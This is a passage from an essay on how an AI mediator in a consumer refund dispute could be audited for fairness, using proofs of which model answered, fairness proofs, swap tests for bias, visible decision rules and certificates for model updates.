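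FlashProve is a research prototype that handles at most 1,024 tokens (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). That might be enough for two short statements, but not for a week of mediation. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves longer exchanges with smaller models. Proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model costs 6.4 cents, so fifty would cost $3.20, compared with Adri's fee of $299. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

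Both systems prove what a version of the model that uses only whole numbers would produce. Solberg's version chose the same next token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. An audit of the ordinary model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the whole-number version, so the auditor has to test that version.

Private talks cause a harder problem, because Nadia would need the model's input as well as its answer to check a FlashProve proof, and the input would include whatever the platform told the mediator in confidence. An independent auditor could check the proof for her. Song's design can keep hidden prompts and other context secret. It works with ordinary models because it allows for small rounding errors in each calculation it checks, and it reduces the work by checking only random samples of the computation. With the default settings, however, a provider could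 replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass, and changing "$300" to "$150" takes only one or two tokens. Song offers stricter settings, but lowering the tolerance from a half to a tenth makes proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

### Proving that a model is fair

FairProof, the system built by Yadav and colleagues, proves something about fairness itself. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application with details x\*. The bank calculates a number ε such that the model makes the same decision for every application x with

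‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ignores sensitive details such as race and sex. The customer therefore learns that no change to those details would have altered the decision, even if other details had also changed slightly. This amounts to a swap test of the customer's case that covers every possible swap. The proof shows that the bank calculated ε correctly from its committed model, which stays secret.

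Two later systems handle larger models. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates from the model's weights and summary statistics about the groups. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, which mainly proves that small changes to an input can't change the result.

| System | Largest model | Time to generate a proof |
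|---|---|---|
| FairProof | About 130 parameters, according to Zhang and colleagues | About 1.2 minutes per person on one dataset |
| PANDA | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |
| FairZK | 47 million parameters | 5.7 minutes |

The model used to test FlashProve is about 8,500 times larger than the largest model in the table. Even much faster proofs wouldn't make these methods suitable for mediation. A loan application may have a box for sex that software can change, but clues about who Nadia is are spread throughout her messages. Equal approval rates are also a poor standard for disputes, because one group may bring stronger claims.

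A more practical approach is to run an ordinary swap test and prove which model answered. Running 200 short disputes in two versions takes 400 requests. At FlashProve's published speed, proving them would take about an hour on one graphics card if each used the full 1,024 tokens. Solberg notes that FlashProve proves only the next token by default, but that is enough for a one-word verdict. The auditor should choose the disputes after the platform has committed to its model, so that the platform can't tailor the model to the test. The proofs would establish how the committed model answered, but someone would still have to judge whether the disputes were a good sample.

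### Rerunning Nadia's own case

Nadia could ask for a swap test of her own dispute. That test comes closest to showing whether the mediator treated her fairly, but she can't run it herself because she doesn't have the platform's private submissions. The deployer or an auditor would have to do it, using the same version of the system. For large models, this takes only a few more runs.

Replacing the platform's name with that of an unknown shop, and Nadia's name with those of other customers, is a better test of impartiality than exchanging the two parties' names, which would have a shopping platform complaining to Nadia about a laptop. If the proposed refund rises when the seller is an unknown shop, the mediator probably favours the platform.

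Rerunning a dispute once isn't enough to test a mediator for bias. If proposals vary by a standard deviation of $30 between identical runs, ten runs of each version would give a margin of error of about $26 for the difference between their averages, and a hundred runs of each would reduce it to about $8. Even then, the test would not detect a mediator that favours all sellers or one that accepts the same doctored photograph as genuine every time.

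The parties also shouldn't be free to rerun the case with new statements. Nadia could use repeated runs to find out which facts the platform had disclosed in private, and the platform could do the same to her. The auditor should report only whether the irrelevant changes affected the proposal.

### Moving the fairness rule outside the model

The Habermas Machine's team argues that designers should build fairness into a visible step, such as its voting rule, instead of relying on a language model to be fair. When the team tested the system with parts removed, the vote on predicted rankings contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

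Nadia's mediator could work similarly. The model would estimate her chance of winning in court, and ordinary software would multiply $600 by that estimate. Anyone could check the multiplication without secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. If the refund is $150, Nadia can work out that the model estimated her chance at 25%. That estimate may still be biased, but she can see it and challenge it.

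A visible rule can reveal secrets, though. In the piano sale, suppose the software proposes the midpoint between the two walk-away values. If it proposes $600, the seller who reported $400 can work out that the buyer reported $800. Zero-knowledge proofs can't prevent this, because the proposal itself reveals the figure. Rules based on shared evidence avoid the problem, but they can't account for what each side privately needs.

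### Designs that need less trust

Nadia and the platform could each choose a mediator, and the two mediators could work together. In arbitration with three arbitrators, each side often appoints one. This reduces the platform's control, but each mediator may end up acting as an advocate for the side that chose it. It also favors the party with more experience of the systems. Suppose most systems would propose an average of $300, but the platform knows one that averages $240. If Nadia picks at random and the parties settle halfway between the two proposals, her expected refund is $270. A consumer association that kept records of the systems could help her choose better. If the two mediators had to agree on a proposal instead, the platform could wait longer than Nadia for an agreement.

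Showing Nadia both mediators' proposals, with reasons, would help more than averaging them, because she would see that $150 isn't the only reasonable figure. But if the platform runs a single mediator that offers three proposals, all three could be low, so she should be able to add her own or get one from a different system.

Human review can catch a misread message or an absurd proposal, provided the reviewer reads the submissions and doesn't report to the platform. But a reviewer who sees one case at a time won't notice if refunds are $5 too low on average. Detecting that bias requires statistics from many cases.

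How much a right to leave protects Nadia depends on her alternative. If the platform keeps her $600 when talks fail, and its terms rule out court, she may accept $150 however unfair it is. The right protects her much more if she can go to a cheap small claims court or an independent ombudsman. Mediation produces no decision to appeal, but the rules could give consumers two weeks to cancel a settlement, so that Nadia has time to show it to an adviser. Some settlements would then take longer to become final, but a large platform can easily handle the delay.

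### Updates and unearned confidence

Any change to the model or prompt, even a spelling correction, produces a new fingerprint. The fingerprint can't show whether the change was harmless. Requiring a new audit for every update would discourage useful ones, such as a defence against a new kind of prompt injection.

A deployer could instead rerun the auditor's tests automatically before each update, and keep using the old version for disputes already under way. The auditor should keep some test disputes secret so that the developer can't train the next version to pass them. If the deployer rents the model from a developer, it also needs to know when the developer changes it. The developer could easily promise in writing to report changes, and attestation would let the deployer check that it does.

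A vague certificate could make people trust a mediator more than it deserves. Nadia could see the words "independently verified", assume that $150 is fair and never ask anyone else, even though the certificate might establish only that the platform ran the model it named. Leaving systems untested wouldn't solve the problem, because people may trust a polished mediator anyway. A useful certificate would give the system's fingerprint, the date, the kinds of disputes tested and the smallest bias the audit could detect. Regulators, courts and consumer groups could check these details, even though most consumers wouldn't read them.

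The signed records would also be useful if an auditor's new test later showed that version 7 favoured the platform. The records would identify every customer whose case version 7 handled, and the rules could let those customers reopen their settlements. Nadia could then ask for more than $150 without having to find the bias herself.
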